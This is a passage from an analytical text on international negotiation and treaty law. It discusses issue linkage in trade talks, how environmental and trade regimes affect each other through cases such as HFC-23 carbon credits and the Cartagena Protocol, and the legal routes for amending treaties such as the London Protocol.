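Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, shows that adding issues or parties can create room for agreement, shrink it or destroy it. Suppose a package of two issues gives states A and B a combined gain of 6, but also needs the consent of a third state, C, which loses 1 on each issue. C will block the package unless A and B pay it to agree, and it may hold out for nearly all of their gain. With four states in C's position, the losses come to 8, which is more than A and B gain and so more than they could compensate. But a new party can help if it brings money or takes on some of the risk.

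A bargain can also fail when a promise is hard to honour. Suppose B makes its concession now and A must make its own in ten years. Ignoring any loss from the delay, B gives up 2 for a possible 5, so it should refuse unless it thinks A is more than 40 per cent likely to keep its word. When the time comes, A can save 2 by breaking its promise. If B can then withdraw its own concession, A would risk losing 5 to save 2, so it has good reason to comply. B lacks this protection if its concession can't be undone.

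In this example, the threat of losing issue one is stronger than it needs to be to make A comply on issue two. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* argues that linkage can apply this spare enforcement power to another issue. It also finds that linkage has the opposite effect when the issues are complements, meaning that progress on each makes the other more valuable. Linkage can also put the host regime at risk. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that tying a public good to another benefit may increase the number of states cooperating on the public good but reduce the number cooperating on the other benefit.

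The reason for linking two issues may affect how long the deal lasts. Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, calls a linkage *tactical* if it serves only as leverage and *substantive* if it rests on shared knowledge of a real connection. Developing countries made a tactical linkage in the law of the sea talks by tying deep-sea mining to ships' right of passage through straits. Haas expects a purely tactical deal to last only as long as the interests that produced it.

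### Intellectual property: accepted in a package

The trade regime grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 and has centred on the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. It attracts proposals from other fields because nearly every government wants access to foreign markets, which its trading partners can take away.

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–1994), the United States, the European Community and Japan wanted minimum standards for patents, copyright and trademarks. India and Brazil led the opposition. The older treaties on intellectual property let countries refuse patents on medicines. India granted patents only on the process for making a drug, so its firms could sell cheap copies if they found another way to make it.

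The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires patents that last at least 20 years from filing in almost every field of technology, including medicines. In return for developing countries accepting these new standards, rich countries promised to end their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to reduce some of their protection for farmers.

Pressure also played a part. In 1988 the United States had imposed punitive tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil would not grant patents on medicines. At the end of the round, governments had to accept almost the whole package or none of it. The United States and the European Community then left the old GATT, so a country that stayed out of the WTO would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. For such a country, the choice resembled the threat that leaves B 2 worse off as much as it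 resembled the exchange that leaves B 3 better off.

Patients, health services and firms that used foreign technology paid for TRIPS through higher prices and royalties. Clothing exporters in the same countries gained, but they had no duty to compensate the patients. The exporters also had to wait, because importing countries kept about half of the trade under quotas until the ten-year phase-out ended on 1 January 2005. India had to begin granting product patents on medicines the same day. Later that year, the United States and the European Union negotiated new limits on clothing from China.

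Any WTO member can enforce TRIPS by bringing a complaint. The United States won a case against India over patent applications in 1997, and India changed its law in 1999. A winning government can also retaliate in a different area of trade if the loser doesn't comply. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to suspend some intellectual property protection for European firms because Europe's banana rules broke trade law. Linkage therefore gave a small country a threat against a much larger trading partner, although Ecuador never carried it out.

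### Labour standards: turned away

At the WTO's first ministerial conference, held in Singapore in December 1996, the United States, France, Norway and other governments wanted the WTO to work on basic labour standards, such as bans on forced labour and the right to form unions. Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would use such rules to keep out cheap goods. The ministers affirmed their commitment to the standards but made the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, responsible for them. They added that nobody should question the advantage of low-wage countries.

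Supporters of adding labor standards to the WTO had offered nothing comparable to the end of the textile quotas. Low-wage exporters would have borne most of the cost, and they feared that the standards would be enforced through trade sanctions against them. The ILO relies mainly on reporting and persuasion, so sending the subject there also removed that threat. During the 1999 Seattle conference, President Clinton said that he eventually wanted sanctions. His statement confirmed the objectors' fears and contributed to the collapse of the talks, along with disputes over farming and other subjects.

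The United States had more success when it gave something in return. In a 1999 agreement, it offered Cambodia larger quotas for clothing exports to the United States if working conditions in Cambodian factories improved, and the ILO sent inspectors. Factories bore the cost of the improvements, and the United States decided each year how much extra quota Cambodia had earned.

Some trade agreements with fewer members also include labour rules. *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Linkages* examines why American agreements include labour, environmental and security issues. In such talks, the United States can offer a few partners access to its large market. But even in these agreements, the trade purpose can limit the labour rules. In 2017 a panel rejected an American labour complaint against Guatemala under their regional trade agreement, largely because the United States had not proved that Guatemala's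 failures affected trade.

### Fisheries subsidies: accepted after a subtraction

Many governments subsidise fishing fleets, which can then keep fishing when they would otherwise lose money. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), which supports tighter rules, calls harmful subsidies a key driver of overfishing. WTO members began negotiating on them in 2001 and adopted an agreement in June 2022.

According to WRI's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025), the agreement prohibits subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. It also prohibits subsidies for fishing overfished stocks unless measures are in place to rebuild them. To enter into force, it needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, or 111 governments. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, reports that Brazil, Kenya, Viet Nam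 and Tonga brought the total past 111 on 15 September 2025.

Governments reached this agreement partly by dropping limits on subsidies that help fleets grow too large. Earlier drafts included those limits, but India wanted a 25-year exemption for developing countries, and ministers removed them rather than lose the rest of the agreement. At the same conference they adopted decisions on food, electronic commerce and patents on Covid-19 vaccines. The wider package gave more governments something they wanted, but it's hard to tell which concession was made in return for which.

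Supporters of stronger limits got a promise of further talks, with an unusual penalty if the talks fail. If members don't adopt fuller rules by September 2029, four years after the agreement entered into force, it ends unless they decide to keep it. Governments that value the current rules therefore have a reason to finish the talks, but a government that dislikes them may prefer to wait for the agreement to end.

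The agreement costs some fishing firms their subsidies, and donor governments contribute to a voluntary fund that helps developing countries carry it out. The UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO, has offered to help with implementation (FAO 2025), but it has no role in punishing violations.

That power lies with WTO members. Flora IP's *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force* (2025) notes that the agreement is now in the annex containing the WTO's rules on trade in goods. Members can therefore use the WTO's dispute system, but that system was weaker in 2025 than when TRIPS began because the appeals body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government could block a ruling by appealing. The fisheries rules also bind only the governments that have accepted them, and India had not done so when they took effect.

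### Evidence from military alliances

It is hard to test whether linkage helps governments agree, because treaty collections leave out failed talks. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched published diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances and added them to a database of signed alliances. His full collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state. Of these, 127 ended without an agreement.

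In 1816, Spain asked for British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain demanded in return that Spain open the colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

Poast's main test matched negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included an offer of trade terms to similar negotiations that did not. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have recorded fewer of the offers made in failed talks, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When he allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 percentage points.

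Even the lower figure would be a large effect, but it rests on very few cases. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, and some of those took place before 1860, when offers were associated with a 51-point fall in the chance of agreement. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, though the result makes sense if governments placed little value on trade deals before free trade became widespread. Diplomats may also have offered trade terms mainly when an alliance was already close to being agreed, which matching on army size, geography and similar facts can't rule out.

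Poast overgeneralises when he argues that linkage should work elsewhere if it worked when a state's survival was at stake. The negotiations he studied had two to five participants, while a proposal at the WTO needs the consent of more than 160 members, many of which may be in C's position. According to ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, his later book emphasises whether states have compatible war plans and attractive alternatives. A trade offer may help governments that already roughly agree on the main subject, but his evidence doesn't show that it can replace that agreement.

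### Does the consent last?

The main objection to trading one issue for another is that a government may stop supporting the rule once it has received what it was promised in return. Disputes over medicines partly support this objection. In 1997 South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper, and 39 drug companies went to court to stop it. The companies withdrew the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests over the price of AIDS drugs. Two months later the United States dropped a WTO complaint about Brazil's patent law.

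In November 2001 WTO members declared that governments could decide when to grant a *compulsory licence*, which lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent. In 2003 they also allowed exports of medicines made under such licences to countries that could not make their own. The procedure was so cumbersome that in its first twenty years only Rwanda imported medicine under it. India and South Africa asked for a much wider suspension of patents during the Covid-19 pandemic, but in 2022 they obtained only a narrow decision on vaccines.

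Developing countries accepted TRIPS and then worked to reduce the burden it placed on them, much as Haas would expect of a tactical deal. They changed how the agreement applied but left its basic duties in place. No WTO member has withdrawn over TRIPS, but this is weak evidence of consent, since a government can't leave TRIPS without leaving the WTO and losing its trade rights. Still, TRIPS shows that a linked rule can survive for decades after many of its parties come to resent it.

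Defenders of linkage can reply that the concession can be ongoing. Market access is valuable every year, and other governments can withdraw it, so it gives a state a continuing reason to follow the rule. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether linked agreements are more reliable by studying *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals and have trouble finding dependable allies. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke fewer promises to them. Allies that agreed to trade provisions may have cared more about the buffer state to begin with, so the provisions may not explain the whole difference.

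A rule can also gain new supporters after the original concession ends. Cambodia's quota bonus became worthless when the quotas ended in 2005, but the ILO's factory inspections continued, partly because foreign clothing brands wanted them. The 1999 agreement had not provided for that support. A negotiator who can't count on such support can spread the concession over the life of the rule and keep the right to withdraw it if the other side stops complying.

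## Tracing how the host and other regimes will affect each other

Another institution's rules can work against a bargain that satisfies every member of the host regime. A guest problem usually falls under another regime already, as HFCs did under the climate convention, and trade or finance rules may cover the same goods and firms. Once the problem is attached, the host and these other regimes therefore affect each other.

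The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Sebastian Oberthür have developed a detailed method for tracing such effects. They treat each effect as a one-way causal link from a *source* institution to a *target* institution. They study how an effect gets from one regime to the other, whereas the theory of spillovers is about whether states have a reason to join two regimes.

### Four mechanisms

Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, describe four routes by which one regime can affect another. Knowledge and commitments change what members of the affected regime decide. Behaviour and physical links change how well its existing rules work, regardless of what its members decide.

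A transfer of knowledge begins when one institution produces something new, such as a scientific report or a working procedure. Someone takes it to another institution, where it changes what some decision-makers want and then what they jointly decide. The two institutions need not share members or subjects, and either a secretariat or a government can pass on the idea. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol modeled their compliance system on the Montreal Protocol's. An institution can also start the transfer by asking for help. The parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, asked the World Customs Organization to adapt its product codes so that customs officers could enforce CITES's trade limits. Members of the receiving institution are free to refuse, so they rarely adopt anything that harms it.

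Commitments rely on obligation instead of persuasion. The members of one institution agree on a duty that binds at least one state that also belongs to a second institution. That state then changes what it wants in the second institution, which changes what the members decide there. This can happen only if the two institutions share some members and some subject matter. A duty that states merely expect to accept can have the same effect.

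Whether a commitment made in one institution helps another depends mainly on the aims of the two. States around the north-east Atlantic banned the dumping and burning of waste at sea, and their ban led to similar measures in the global treaty on dumping. Governments at the North Sea Conferences made political promises to reduce pollution, then turned them into binding law under the north-east Atlantic treaty, to which most of them belonged. In both cases the institutions shared an aim. If the aims conflict, states risk accepting incompatible duties, and they have to settle which institution governs what.

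A regime's rules can help or hinder another institution by changing what firms, citizens or governments do, even if that institution's members make no decision themselves. For example, the Kyoto Protocol gave countries a reason to plant fast-growing trees that absorb carbon, but such plantations can displace the varied forests that the Convention on Biological Diversity is meant to preserve.

Physical links connect the things that two institutions ultimately protect. In an example from Arild Underdal, one treaty protects cod and another protects herring. Cod eat herring, so if the cod treaty works, herring will decline even if the herring fleet fishes as before.

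### A collection of 163 cases

The evidence on how often these effects help or harm comes mainly from *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance* (Oberthür and Gehring 2006). Specialists studied six international regimes, including those on climate, endangered species and world trade, and five European Union directives. They looked for ways each one affected other institutions or was affected by them, whether or not the effects had attracted political attention. They found 163 cases and coded them all by the same criteria, including the mechanism, whether anyone had intended the effect, and whether it helped the affected institution achieve its own aim.

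About half of the cases worked through behaviour and about 40 per cent through commitments. Transfers of knowledge were much rarer. The effect helped the target institution in a clear majority of cases and harmed it in only about a quarter. Where both institutions dealt with the environment, more than 80 per cent of the effects were helpful. Most effects that crossed from one policy field to another, such as from trade to the environment, were harmful.

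Governments rarely set out to harm another institution. They responded collectively to most harmful effects but took no collective action on about 80 per cent of the helpful ones. In about 30 per cent of all cases, governments accepted a benefit without trying to increase it. Gehring and Oberthür think people react more strongly to the risk of a loss than to a possible gain.

These figures are evidence against the assumption that overlapping treaties mostly hinder each other, but they don't give the odds for a new attachment. Oberthür and Gehring warn that their sample is not statistically representative and that the findings may not hold outside environmental policy. They expect deliberate harm to be more common in fields such as security. They also left out physical links, which are hard to trace, and favored effects with few intermediate steps. Transfers of knowledge may be undercounted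 too, since officials can learn from another institution without leaving a record.

Counting also gives every case the same weight, so a borrowed compliance procedure counts as much as a subsidy worth hundreds of millions of euros a year. The total also depends on where the analyst divides one case from the next. *Interplay* acknowledges that researchers still knew very little about how large the effects were. *Managing regime complexity* (2021) introduces a newer dataset that covers only conflicts between institutions, but records whether governments handled them cooperatively and how the outcome distributed gains and losses.

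### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, governments and companies in rich countries could meet part of their climate targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. Destroying HFC-23 was among the cheapest ways to earn credits, because each tonne of the gas counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

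HFC-23 forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. The scheme credited up to 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22. Destroying the gas cost roughly €0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits often sold for €10 or more. A factory could therefore earn the following from each tonne of HCFC-22, in addition to the price of the refrigerant itself:

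| HFC-23 credited | Price of a credit | Income from credits | Income after destruction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | €10 | €3,510 | €3,440 |
| 10 kg | €10 | €1,170 | €1,147 |
| 10 kg | €0.50 | €59 | €35 |

The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from HFC-23 credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits expected by 2012 would be worth €4.7 billion, while paying factories to destroy the HFC-23 would cost less than €100 million.

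Nineteen factories joined the scheme, eleven of them in China. Together they expected to earn about 80 million credits a year, worth €800 million at €10 each. China taxed the income from its factories' credits at 65 per cent, so the state received much of the money.

In this case, the climate regime affected the ozone regime through behaviour, by giving factories a reason to make more of a chemical that the ozone parties wanted to phase out. This incentive could also harm the climate regime itself, since a factory that produced extra HFC-23 in order to destroy it earned credits for no real cut, and the buyers of those credits could then emit more.

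In 2005 the climate parties recognised that credits for new HCFC-22 factories could increase world production. The scheme admitted only existing factories, with a ceiling based on their past output. These limits reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In 2011 the researcher Lambert Schneider found that some factories had generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

Later that year the scheme's board cut the amount it would credit to 10 kilograms per tonne of HCFC-22. The European Union, the largest buyer, had already decided to bar these credits from its emissions trading system starting in May 2013. By then an oversupply of credits of all kinds had pushed their price below €1. The climate regime's board reduced the incentive, but the loss of buyers and the fall in price did most to end it.

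The ozone parties had no authority over the credits for destroying HFC-23. In 2007 they brought forward the limits on HCFCs in developing countries, but those limits did not cover HCFCs used as feedstocks. The Kigali Amendment later replaced the payment with a duty to destroy HFC-23.

The gap between those two arrangements may have led to higher HFC-23 emissions. The difference between reported and measured emissions grew from 2015, after the credits had lost nearly all their value. Some factories may have stopped running equipment that no longer earned them money, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

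### Biosafety in the shadow of trade law

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Governments adopted it in 2000 as a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it is itself an example of attachment. In an article also called *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, Oberthür and Gehring (2006) trace how the Protocol and the WTO influenced each other through commitments.

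Trade negotiators had acted first. Under the older trade rules, a country could restrict genetically modified products as long as it treated foreign and domestic ones alike. In 1994 governments adopted the WTO agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. It requires import restrictions on these grounds to be based on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Where the evidence is insufficient, a country may restrict imports as a precaution, but it must use the available information, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

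The biosafety talks began in 1995 and soon affected the WTO. In 1999 Canada, Japan and the United States proposed that the WTO work on biotechnology. Developing countries led the opposition and pointed to the talks already under way. States that had promised to write rules under the biodiversity convention had little reason to write a second set elsewhere. This effect is easy to overlook because it kept the WTO from adopting a rule.

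Trade commitments influenced the Protocol in turn. The United States, Canada, Argentina and three other exporters, known as the Miami Group, wanted a clause giving existing agreements priority over the Protocol. Oberthür and Gehring argue that these countries would have opposed strict limits even without the WTO. WTO rules made more difference to the European Union and many developing countries, which wanted strong protection but were reluctant to accept duties they could not reconcile with trade law.

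The Protocol accordingly requires scientific risk assessments, as the SPS Agreement does. It gives countries more freedom to take precautionary measures, because it doesn't require such measures to be provisional. Countries may also consider social and economic effects, but only in ways consistent with their other international obligations. The strictest procedure, under which an exporter needs the importing country's agreement in advance, generally doesn't apply to organisms meant for food, feed or processing, which make up about 90 per cent of the trade.

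Negotiators settled the Protocol's rank relative to existing agreements by giving each side a statement it liked in the preamble. The preamble states that the Protocol does not change rights and duties under those agreements, and also that it is not subordinate to them.

The institution that regulates first has an advantage, because the next one has to work around its rules. Most environmental treaties set a minimum level of protection and let countries do more. The Protocol comes close to setting a maximum as well, because a country that goes further may break trade law. Timing may not be the only reason one regime prevails over another. In a study of conflicts between regimes, Zelli (2011) also considers differences in knowledge and power.

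Oberthür and Gehring expected WTO judges to avoid open conflict with the Protocol. A WTO panel ruling later in 2006 only partly supported this. The panel found that the European Union had unduly delayed approvals of genetically modified products between 1999 and 2003. It declined to take the Protocol into account because not all WTO members were parties to it. None of the complainants (the United States, Canada and Argentina) had joined. The panel did not find the Protocol incompatible with trade law, but its ruling leaves a host's members exposed when an outsider challenges them in another forum.

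By 2008, more than twenty environmental agreements contained trade measures, but Gehring and Oberthür report that nobody had brought a WTO dispute over the implementation of one. They see this as a sign that the trade and environmental fields have divided the work fairly well. It may also mean that negotiators avoided measures they feared a WTO panel would reject.

### A procedure for a proposed attachment

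The first step is to list the institutions that already govern the guest problem, the goods and firms involved, and the money that would pay for compliance. The list should include national and regional rules that could significantly affect a market. HFC-23 credits, for example, had little value without European buyers, whose withdrawal helped end the trade. A list limited to the ozone and climate treaties would have missed them.

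The next step is to examine each rule separately. In *Exploring regime interaction*, Gehring and Oberthür (2004) point out that the Montreal Protocol helped the climate through its rules on CFCs but harmed it by encouraging HFCs. A single assessment of how the ozone regime affects the climate regime would hide this difference. They recommend starting with the most important and direct effects, since there isn't time to trace them all.

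The mechanism depends first on whether the target's members must decide anything before the effect occurs. If they must, the effect works through knowledge when they are free to ignore that knowledge, and through a commitment when an existing or expected duty limits some of them. If they need not decide anything, the effect may work through a change in someone's behaviour. If nobody under the target's rules has acted differently, the link is probably physical.

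The mechanism also helps show who could correct a harmful effect. The target's members can reject an unsuitable model. States that belong to both institutions can reconcile their commitments by rewording a rule, and judges may do so by interpreting it. The source's members can change a rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. If they refuse, the target's members may have to adopt their own rule. If the link is physical, both institutions may need to adjust their goals together, as the cod and herring treaties would.

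The table applies this to the Kigali Amendment. The list is partial and includes one effect that had ended before governments adopted the Amendment.

| Source and target | Mechanism | Effect on the target | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate to ozone | Knowledge | Helpful: the ozone parties took over the climate regime's warming values for counting HFCs | The ozone parties, if the values become outdated |
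| Climate to ozone | Behaviour | Harmful: HFC-23 credits rewarded making HCFC-22 | The climate scheme's board and the buyers |
| Ozone to climate | Behaviour | Helpful: countries use fewer HFCs | No correction needed |
| Ozone to climate | Behaviour | Possibly harmful: a country can count its HFC cuts towards its climate target and cut less carbon dioxide | Each government, when it sets its next climate target |
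| WTO to ozone | Commitment | Restrictive: the ban on HFC trade with states outside the Amendment, due in 2033, must be compatible with trade law | The ozone parties, and WTO members or judges |

The possible loss of carbon dioxide cuts is the easiest of these to miss, because it results from a successful HFC phase-down. If a country would have met its climate target anyway, cutting HFCs may let it cut less carbon dioxide and still meet the target, leaving its total emissions unchanged. A government can prevent this by setting a stricter target that takes the HFC cuts into account.

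### Effects of the whole set

The main objection to this method is that some effects, which social scientists call *emergent properties*, may arise only from a whole set of institutions. Examining how one institution affects another, one pair at a time, would miss them. In his foreword to the 2006 book, Oran Young calls the method reductionist and notes that other scholars prefer to study the larger sets directly. He leaves open which approach will prove more fruitful.

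Oberthür and Gehring reply that an analyst can split a situation into pairs of regimes and then recombine them. Some pairs form a chain. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste was weak at first, so African and other developing countries adopted regional bans on waste imports. Those bans strengthened the governments that wanted the global convention to prohibit exports from rich to poorer countries, and its parties eventually agreed to this prohibition. Other pairs form a cluster around one problem, as in the Baltic Sea, where a regional treaty and several global ones all affect pollution. They admit that their book had hardly begun to study such combinations.

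Recombining the pairs of institutions works well for the Basel Convention because each step led to the next, but it is harder when the size of one effect depends on a third institution. The harm that HFC-23 credits did to the ozone regime depended on the price in the European market and on how much HCFC-22 the ozone parties still allowed developing countries to make. An analyst could identify each of those links correctly and still misjudge their combined effect. One practical check is to imagine changing one institution at a time, such as the main buyer leaving or a deadline moving forward, and work out how the change would affect the others.

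Studying the whole set of institutions also matters when someone proposes to simplify it. Gehring and Oberthür argue that apparent duplication can be useful, because one institution may have more members while another has stronger means of enforcement. Moving a problem into one host can lose that advantage. It also would not remove a real conflict of aims, since a single body responsible for both climate and biodiversity would still have to decide whether to plant fast-growing trees or protect a natural forest.

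## Choosing the legal route

Once governments have settled on a host, they have to choose how to change its law. They have five main routes, from reinterpreting the existing treaty text to adopting a separate protocol. Routes that require more of each state usually take longer, but governments can use them to create more demanding duties. The delays in the table come from the cases discussed below.

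| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | How a state opts out | Usual delay | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reading | In practice all parties, openly or by silence | All parties | It can't, but it can dispute the reading | None | A court finds that the words don't stretch that far |
| Decision of the parties | Usually all, by consensus | Nobody, unless the treaty gives decisions legal force | By ignoring it, if it isn't binding | None, or some months if binding | Governments and courts treat it as advice |
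| Annex change | Two-thirds or three-quarters of those voting, if consensus fails | All parties that don't object | By objecting before a deadline | 3 to 20 months | The change goes beyond the annex's purpose |
| Amendment | A majority to adopt it, then a set number of ratifications | Only states that ratify | By not ratifying | 2 to 24 years, or longer | Parties to one treaty have different duties |
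| Protocol | The states that negotiate it, then a set number of ratifications | Only states that join | By not joining | 1 to 10 years | Two overlapping treaties with different members |

The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea and its stricter 1996 Protocol are a good test because their parties have tried most of these routes on two new problems. One is storing carbon dioxide in rock under the seabed. The other is ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide.

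### New readings and decisions

Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret a treaty. The reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later agreements between the parties about the meaning also count, as does later practice that shows such an agreement.

A treaty's existing words can cover new activities. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use a river on its border with Nicaragua for purposes of commerce. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that commerce now included carrying tourists, because the two states had chosen a general term for a treaty with no end date. But interpretation must stop short of amending the treaty. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice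 alone. A majority can't impose an interpretation either. In a 2014 whaling case, the Court held that resolutions some parties opposed don't show agreement among all of them.

The London parties addressed ocean fertilisation by reinterpreting the existing text. The Protocol bans the dumping of any waste that is not on a list of exceptions. The *Protocol van 1996 bij het Verdrag inzake de voorkoming van verontreiniging* (Overheid.nl, 1996) defines dumping as deliberate disposal. It excludes placing matter in the sea for another purpose, unless this is contrary to the Protocol's aims. A company that spreads iron to feed plankton could therefore argue that it isn't disposing of the iron.

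In 2008 the parties adopted a resolution to close this gap. They agreed that fertilisation should be allowed only if it was legitimate scientific research, and that any other fertilisation should count as contrary to the treaties' aims. On that reading, commercial fertilisation is dumping. In 2010 the parties added a framework for judging whether a project is research, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a page by the International Maritime Organization, the treaties' secretariat.

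The resolution required one meeting and no ratifications, but it created no formal duty. In July 2012 a private company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada, although Canada was a party to the Protocol. The following year the parties adopted a binding amendment.

A decision can bind every party if the treaty already provides for that. The Montreal Protocol does so for *adjustments*, which change the limits on chemicals it already controls. Unlike amendments, adjustments enter into force automatically, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. If the parties can't reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An outvoted state can avoid the adjustment only by leaving the Protocol.

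The parties used both adjustment and amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments that tightened existing limits took effect in March 1991, and the amendment that added new chemicals took effect in August 1992. The parties could not have added HFCs by adjustment, because the Protocol didn't yet control them. Now that the Kigali Amendment has added them, the parties can tighten the HFC limits by adjustment for every state that has ratified it.

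### Annex changes that bind unless a state objects

When the London Protocol entered into force in March 2006, the list of exceptions in its first annex did not include carbon dioxide, so storing the gas under the seabed was illegal dumping. The parties added it on 2 November 2006. They allowed storage only in geological formations below the seabed, and only for streams that were overwhelmingly carbon dioxide, with no other waste added for disposal.

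A two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt such a change. It binds every party after 100 days, except those that declare in time that they can't accept it. A party that objects can still accept the change later. According to i-law's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (1996), the change entered into force on 10 February 2007, 100 days after its adoption.

An objection would have done little harm here because the change relaxed a ban, so a party that rejected it would have kept the stricter rule for itself. The opt-out matters more when an annex change restricts something, because the new restriction then does not bind the parties that object.

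In May 2019 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted a Norwegian proposal to change three annexes so that most mixed or dirty plastic waste needs the importing country's consent before shipment. Clean plastic sorted for recycling still does not need this consent. Parties had six months from the official notice to object, and the new entries took effect on 1 January 2021, less than 20 months after adoption. Canada objected at first but accepted the changes shortly before they took effect.

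The plastic rule fitted the annexes well. The Convention already applied its consent procedure to some wastes not classed as hazardous, such as household waste, and listed them in a dedicated annex. Governments only had to add another waste to a system that customs officers already used.

This route avoided the long wait for ratification that delayed the Convention's ban on exports from rich to poorer countries. The parties adopted the ban in 1995 as an amendment to the main text, and it entered into force only in December 2019.

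The annex route is quick only after adoption. Governments that know a change will bind them unless they object have good reason to fight it before the vote. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization approved draft changes to an annex of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The changes would limit ships' greenhouse gas emissions and charge for emissions above the limits. They were to take effect 16 months after adoption. The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports that the adoption vote planned for October 2025 never took place, because President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour. Members met again in November 2026 but could not settle their differences. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), they can't adopt the rules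 before 2027.

### An amendment that stalled

The 2006 change let each country store carbon dioxide under its own seabed. A country without suitable rock still couldn't send its carbon dioxide to a neighbour, because Article 6 of the London Protocol bans the export of waste for dumping. That ban is in the main text, so the parties needed an amendment. They adopted one on 30 October 2009, but it has still not entered into force.

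Under Article 21, an amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only for the parties that have accepted it. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counts 15 acceptances. Japan's acceptance on 16 December 2025, recorded in Overheid.nl's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol to the Convention*, brought the total to 16. Germany's parliament approved the amendment in March 2026, so Germany could become the seventeenth.

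Dixon, who works for a research programme on carbon capture, counts 55 parties. *From barrier to enabler*, an article by Zero Emissions Platform, a group that advises the European Union on carbon storage, gives 56. The amendment needs acceptances from two-thirds of the parties, which means 37 if there are 55 parties and 38 if there are 56. The article gives 37 because it rounds 37.3 down. The 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation, also in the table, needs the same number of acceptances.

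| Amendment | Acceptances | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export of carbon dioxide (2009) | 16 | 37 or 38 | 21 or 22 |
| Marine geoengineering (2013) | 9 | 37 or 38 | 28 or 29 |

The threshold has also risen. The Protocol had 37 parties in 2009, so the export amendment needed 25 acceptances. Every three states that join the Protocol raise the requirement by two, which widens the shortfall unless enough of them also accept the amendment. Sixteen acceptances in sixteen years have therefore reduced the shortfall by only three or four. Four states accepted in 2025, and at that rate the amendment would take at least five more years to reach the threshold.

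The Basel parties faced a similar problem with their export ban and disagreed over whether the ban needed three-quarters of the current parties or of those in 1995. In 2011 they chose the 1995 membership, which made the target easier to reach. Under the same reading, the London amendment would still be at least nine short of the 25 it would need.

Many London parties have no carbon dioxide to export and nowhere to store it, so accepting the amendment would take up parliamentary time and bring them no benefit. Under Article 21, a state that stays silent for this reason has the same effect on the amendment as one that opposes it.

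### Applying the amendment early

In October 2019 the London parties agreed that any of them could apply the export amendment provisionally, without waiting for it to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to agree to this. Norway proposed the decision, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported it. The exporting and receiving countries don't have to accept the amendment first, but each must send the International Maritime Organization a declaration. They must also agree who will issue and enforce permits, and report that agreement.

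Twelve states had made declarations by late 2025. The Zero Emissions Platform lists 11 bilateral agreements, seven involving Norway. Dixon credits the 2019 resolution with enabling Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project now operating. According to IMO's *Carbon Capture and Sequestration*, the resolution treats provisional application as a preliminary solution, and the parties urge each other to accept the amendment itself.

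This worked because the amendment permits something and only two willing countries need to use the permission. A prohibition is easier to evade, because if only a few states provisionally ban commercial ocean fertilisation, a company can load its ship in another country and sail under another flag. A legal group of the London parties was nonetheless considering provisional application for the 2013 amendment because acceptances were also coming in slowly, according to IEAGHG's *50 years of the London Convention* (2023).

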